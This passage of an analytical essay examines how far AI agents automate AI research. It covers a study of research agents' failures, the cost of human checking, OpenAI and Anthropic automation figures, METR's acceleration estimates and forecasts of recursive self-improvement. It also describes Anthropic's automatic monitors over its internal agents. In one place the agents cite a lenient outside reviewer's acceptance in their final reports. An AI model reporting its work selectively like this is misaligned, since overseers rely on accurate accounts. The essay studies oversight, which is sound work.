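Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's conclusion. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", but agreed from experience that those particular signals do not work, so the experiments themselves may have been right. The agent also proposed a detector that did not depend on the model's internals, which Nguyen considered either identical to an existing method or a simplified version of one. The detector did well on artificial changes to the data and much worse on real ones.

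Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre", but the review does mention one interesting result, that training a model to write in a harmful-sounding style did not make it behave harmfully. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled their own early approaches.

### Five ways in which the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. One was poor judgement of what makes research publishable. The persona agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", with no clear principle. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Training a model on text full of cheerful words and then counting cheerful words will make the trait seem to be under control, whether or not the model's personality has changed more deeply. Africa also noted that the results did not hold up when the agent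 extended the test to ten traits.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The detector agent's own helper reviewed its work in ten rounds and gave it a weak reject every time. The agent responded mostly by adding qualifications and narrowing its claims. In the final review, the helper still objected that testing six hand-designed statistics could not show that nothing would work, and Nguyen wrote almost exactly the same thing. Africa noticed the same tendency in the persona project, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

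The agents were also weak at backtracking. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, based on small tests. It had more than 100 hours left but never started again with a new approach. Instead it set out to argue that the detector it was supposed to design could not exist. The agents did correct smaller problems, and the persona agent used its extra day to try a new method, which failed, but neither reconsidered the project as a whole. The task required them to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

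The agents also managed time and money badly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the persona agent spent $1,130 of its $3,000 and the detector agent $1,235, although both could check their budgets at any time. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models learned from people how long research takes and don't account for how much an agent can do in an hour.

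The last failure was that the agents gradually lost track of their original instructions. They had been told to keep to the NeurIPS limit of nine pages of main text, but both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest of the outside reviewing services, and only one used it. Agents on long projects have to condense their earlier context to make room, and early instructions seem to be among the things that get lost.

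To find out whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The team judged that the new agent failed in much the same way, with experiments that were again too small and no new contribution. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it made the opposite budgeting mistake from Claude's by spending too fast. It went through the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it came to write the paper.

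### How much weight can two papers bear?

The study has five runs on two questions. Two of the runs were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, and these went worse. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they are also coauthors of the study. They had answered the question themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Africa's side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper" hints at this. Some of the core team are also known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and have released the reviews.

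But most of the objections do not depend on who raised them. Anyone can see that a word count is a poor measure of personality, or that six failures do not prove an impossibility. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap in the study. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher with only six days might not have produced a publishable paper either. My guess is that such a researcher would probably have avoided the worst of these mistakes.

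The scaffold may also have held the agents back. Its bug forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the persona agent 5 times, and they lost some context each time. The two runs failed in similar ways despite this difference, and so did the run in Codex. After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents did with their small experiments.

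### Would more reliable agents have succeeded?

The table covers the six projects by Trehan and Chopra and by Kirgis and colleagues, with the detector project listed once for each model. It leaves out the AI Scientist because the main article lists that system's errors in general, not paper by paper. The answers are judgements about what would probably have helped, and nobody has rerun the projects to test them.

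| Project | What went wrong | Fewer mistakes per step? | More attempts? | A better check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | The agent kept returning to outdated software and cut the method down | Yes | Probably not, as both runs failed alike | No, the failure was already obvious |
| World model with a new training signal | A broken baseline ruined everything after it | Only with a better plan | Not with the same plan | Yes, an early look at the baseline's score |
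| Planning under chance | The agent dropped the main method, and the test was too easy | Only partly | Not with the same test | Yes, a review of the plan |
| Jailbreak detection (published) | The agents overlooked meaningless output | Yes | No | Yes, and people supplied it |
| Persona traits | Poor choice of traits, data and measures | No | Perhaps | Not on its own |
| Detector (Claude) | Small tests and a sweeping conclusion | No | Perhaps | Not on its own |
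| Detector (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Small tests and nothing new | No | Perhaps | Not on its own |

An early error spread through later work most clearly in the world-model project. Errors can therefore compound as the sceptics describe, but a check that took almost no effort would have stopped this one early. In the planning project, a programming mistake caused the time-outs, but the agent then made a bad decision about how to respond to them. The Hanabi project does not fit the argument well, because the agent never got far enough for errors to compound.

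A silent error came closest to becoming a finding in the jailbreak project, where people caught it. Nobody has reported that a silent error caused any of the other five projects to fail. This is limited evidence, since an unnoticed error would not appear in these accounts. The risk is clearest in the AI Scientist's incorrect implementations, some of which presumably produced plausible results.

In the three runs with the newest models, the main problem was poor judgement. There was little sign of faulty execution, though Nguyen pointed out that the detector paper describes its method in two incompatible ways. According to the review, clearing this up could have improved the paper's score. But the main objection was to the paper's sweeping conclusion, which a model could have drawn even if it had written bug-free code.

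Sceptics could answer that choosing the wrong data is also a failed step. This is reasonable, but it means that better decisions may help an agent more than more reliable engineering would. Suppose a project has 100 engineering steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and three important decisions, each with a 30% chance. The project then succeeds about 2.4% of the time. Perfect engineering would raise this only to 2.7%, while getting each decision right 60% of the time would raise it to almost 20%. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, 99.9% reliability on coding tasks would do very little for open-ended research.

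More attempts might help with poor judgement if the attempts differed enough. If one run in ten produced a good paper and the runs were independent, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one. At around $1,200 per run, that would cost about $26,000 in model use, which is little for an AI company. Finding the good paper would be harder. Kirgis and colleagues say that in-depth grading takes an expert days, so someone might have to spend weeks reading mostly bad papers. The runs so far also failed in similar ways, even with models from two companies, which suggests that the runs aren't independent.

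AI reviewers could in principle do the sorting. The agents' own reviewers rejected all fourteen drafts they saw of the two Claude papers, and they raised many of the same points as the experts. But none of the drafts was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record of rejections. One of the outside services recommended accepting all four drafts it received, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

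Even a perfect reviewer might not have been enough, because the agents already had good reason to think that their papers fell short. After a rejected draft, they mostly kept the approach and rewrote the caveats, whereas an agent in a loop like autoresearch discards a rejected change and tries something else. Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem in much shorter tasks, where agents often noticed a mistake and still failed.

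A scaffold could force an agent to start afresh after a certain number of rejections. The agents could already create helpers that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to restart. Someone also has to enforce such rules. Kirgis and colleagues asked for 48 hours of exploration unless a helper agent judged that less was enough, and the persona agent's helper approved on the first try.

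Six projects are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. The agents with models from 2025 struggled with code, while those with models from 2026 struggled with judgement, but this may not reflect a trend because the projects differed too. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, gave their agents far more time and money than most earlier attempts had. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 for the research itself the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

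## How much do people still correct the agents inside AI companies?

In those projects, people stepped in only occasionally. Inside AI companies, agents usually work alongside researchers who read their results, correct their mistakes and decide what happens next. When a researcher catches a mistake, it doesn't spoil later steps, so an agent that often fails can still be useful on a long project, though checking its work takes the researcher's time.

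### The cost of a human check

Suppose a person checks every stage of the earlier ten-stage project and never misjudges one. The agent gets a stage right half the time, so the project takes about 20 attempts and 20 checks. Doing the work by hand would take the person 40 hours per stage, or 400 hours in total. If each check takes two hours, the checking takes 40 hours, a tenth of the time needed to do the work by hand. If each check takes 20 hours, the checking takes 400 hours and the agent saves no labour.

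In general, the agent multiplies the person's output by p × h / c, where p is the agent's success rate per stage, h is the hours a stage takes by hand and c is the hours a check takes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 100% would double the person's output, but raising it from 99% to 99.9%, as the sceptics want, would add less than 1% unless it let the person stop checking.

Checking open-ended research can be slow. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, said that an expert needs days to grade an agent's paper in depth. A reviewer who hurries will miss more silent errors.

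The work that people keep also limits how fast the whole project can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people still do a share s of the work at their old pace, and agents do the rest k times faster, the whole goes 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k) times faster:

| Share left to people | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
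| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, however good the agents are. If the agents work ten times faster than people, the human tenth takes more than half of the project's time.

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, let agents do some of the reviewing, or check less. Checking less would speed up the work until a missed error turned up in a later result.

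### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

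People also often step in while the agents are working. Over the six months before the announcement, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Not every intervention is a correction, since a researcher may step in to answer a question or change the goal. Some of these tasks might also have succeeded without help.

OpenAI's success rates have other weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the human times are estimates. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These probably include much open-ended work, where success is hardest to define, so leaving them out may make the agents look better than they are.

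Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This is his own reading of the data. OpenAI's text gives no such figure, and its chart groups tasks into broad bands of length, so a figure in minutes has to be interpolated. OpenAI's text does support his broader point that agents need a lot of help on longer tasks. OpenAI also counts assisted successes, so the task length for 80% success would be shorter if agents worked without help.

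Despite these interventions, researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For every eight hours that people in the research organisation worked, agents ran for about 25 hours. Nobody can closely follow that much work in eight hours, so most of it must go unwatched until the agent reports back. The figure measures running time, though, so it includes time agents spend stuck in loops.

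Agents seem to have taken over much of the work of fixing faults in OpenAI's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This fits the earlier evidence that agents are best at fixing mistakes that are easy to notice, since a broken experiment usually produces an error message.

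Agents have taken over much less of the work of deciding what to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to do to communicating the results, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output in August. That measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes only a sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities.

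OpenAI describes its own research rather like the sceptics' chain. It writes that "capabilities advance when all the steps go right together" and that a failure anywhere can constrain the whole process. But a slow or failed step delays the others rather than ruining the work, and at OpenAI there is usually somebody to fix it. The company also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law implies.

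### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a different kind of measure later in September. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, and how independently. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

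- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

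A person still supervises all of the 26% of work that Claude "leads". The index doesn't measure how often people correct Claude, because work could count as AL4 whether the supervisor approves a result at a glance or spends a day repairing it. The index also isn't enough to calculate a speedup with Amdahl's formula. Less than 10% of the work is below AL3, and research could go more than ten times faster if only that part stayed at the old pace, but people also spend time directing and checking the rest, which the index doesn't measure.

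Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. A model may miss the same mistakes as the copy of itself that did the work, and so rate a task as having gone smoothly when an expert would say it needed help. The increase since February is more informative than the 26% itself, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure also doesn't show how many corrections the code needed before it was merged. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from carrying out tasks specified by others, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Writing code can be part of any of these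 stages, so Claude could write most of the code while people still make nearly all the important decisions.

People cannot watch everything the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic built these monitors to catch dangerous behaviour, so they would probably miss an honest mistake, such as misreading an experiment. The researcher who asked for the work has to find that kind of mistake.

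### Is the research going faster?

Heavy use of agents would not speed up research much if people spent most of their time correcting the agents' mistakes. The best test of this so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

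According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain.

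AI may therefore have contributed less than a doubling. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's own estimates were also lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's abilities and risks. That estimate doesn't rule out a doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

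People are still closely involved. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own. Most of the speedup comes from researchers using the models as assistants, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. A research organisation can evidently go much faster even if its agents are not reliable enough to work unsupervised.

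The size of the speed-up is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Agents do best on tasks that are easy to verify, and the benchmarks consist of such tasks, so they may exaggerate progress on other work. METR also considered that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

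Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a financial interest in how fast it appears to be moving.

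### Why employees' estimates are so much higher

In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

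Both figures could be roughly right. If half the work went 12 times faster and the rest stayed at the old pace, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster. But there are good reasons to distrust the higher figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

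Anthropic employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up their labour by a factor of about 1.55, and by about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had little confidence in these numbers, but thought that well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

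Kwa (2026) got a higher figure from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimated the effect on a researcher's total output with several standard economic models, all of which gave a factor of more than two. These estimates rest on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If agents write longer programs, or programs that people later have to repair, the true factor is lower. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

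### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain or the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves and each version speeds up work on the next. Suppose research gets g times faster with each new generation of models, but each generation also takes d times as much research to produce as the last, because the easy ideas run out. Each generation then takes d / g times as long as the one before. If g is 1.3 and d is 1.5, each takes 15% longer, and the acceleration fades. If g is 1.6 and d is still 1.5, each takes 6% less time, and progress keeps speeding up on its own.

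METR's estimate of 1.9 does not show which case applies, because it measures the pace over one year and gives neither g nor d. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

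Human work is one bottleneck that is hard to avoid. If people kept a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times faster than without AI. As it approached that limit, each new generation would add less, and g would fall towards 1. Research could then keep accelerating only if people gave up more of the work or did it much faster. But long before reaching the limit, research could be going several times faster while people still corrected the agents every day.

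METR had similarly argued that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

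### When could people stop correcting the agents?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes it as a system that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet this target while people still corrected its work. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

Others expect people to become unnecessary at around the same time or sooner. The Decoder reported in May that Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. After METR's November assessment, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but added that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

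The last tasks seem likely to be harder to hand over than the earlier ones, since companies give agents the easiest work first. That extrapolation assumes they will be equally easy. The share of work led by Claude rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2028. Even then, Claude would be leading all the work under supervision. Moving from AL4 to AL5 requires working without a supervisor, and by Anthropic's measure no part of the work had reached AL5.

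Models would meet the sceptics' standard later. If METR's horizons keep growing at their recent pace and the success curves keep their shape, models would complete work-week tasks 99.9% of the time by about autumn 2029 on the constant-hazard curve and by mid-2031 on the Weibull curve. Agents could automate real research later than that, because they do worse on messy work, or sooner, because a project doesn't need 99.9% reliability if agents can find and repair their own mistakes.

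Recent evidence has favoured faster forecasts, at least for research in which people still take part. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt had written that he would radically shorten his forecasts if Mythos made employees four times as productive. METR's estimate is well above what he expected, but it measures a company's progress on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that employees became four times as productive.

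The companies might also deliberately slow down, which none of the extrapolations above accounts for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Figures that companies choose to publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to measure and what to release. OpenAI's intervention rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 26% because the two companies use different measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It warns that even extreme scenarios of runaway progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

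In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to measure how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. One measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour. That share should rise as agents replace researchers, but it would also rise if a company trained larger models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work within the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

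Evaluators with that access could measure human correction more directly. For a random sample of projects, they could record how many hours people spent directing, checking and redoing the agents' work, and compare this with how long the projects would have taken by hand. They could also have experts re-examine some of the results that people had already approved, to see how many errors both the agents and their supervisors missed. Intervention rates and automation levels don't measure these missed errors.
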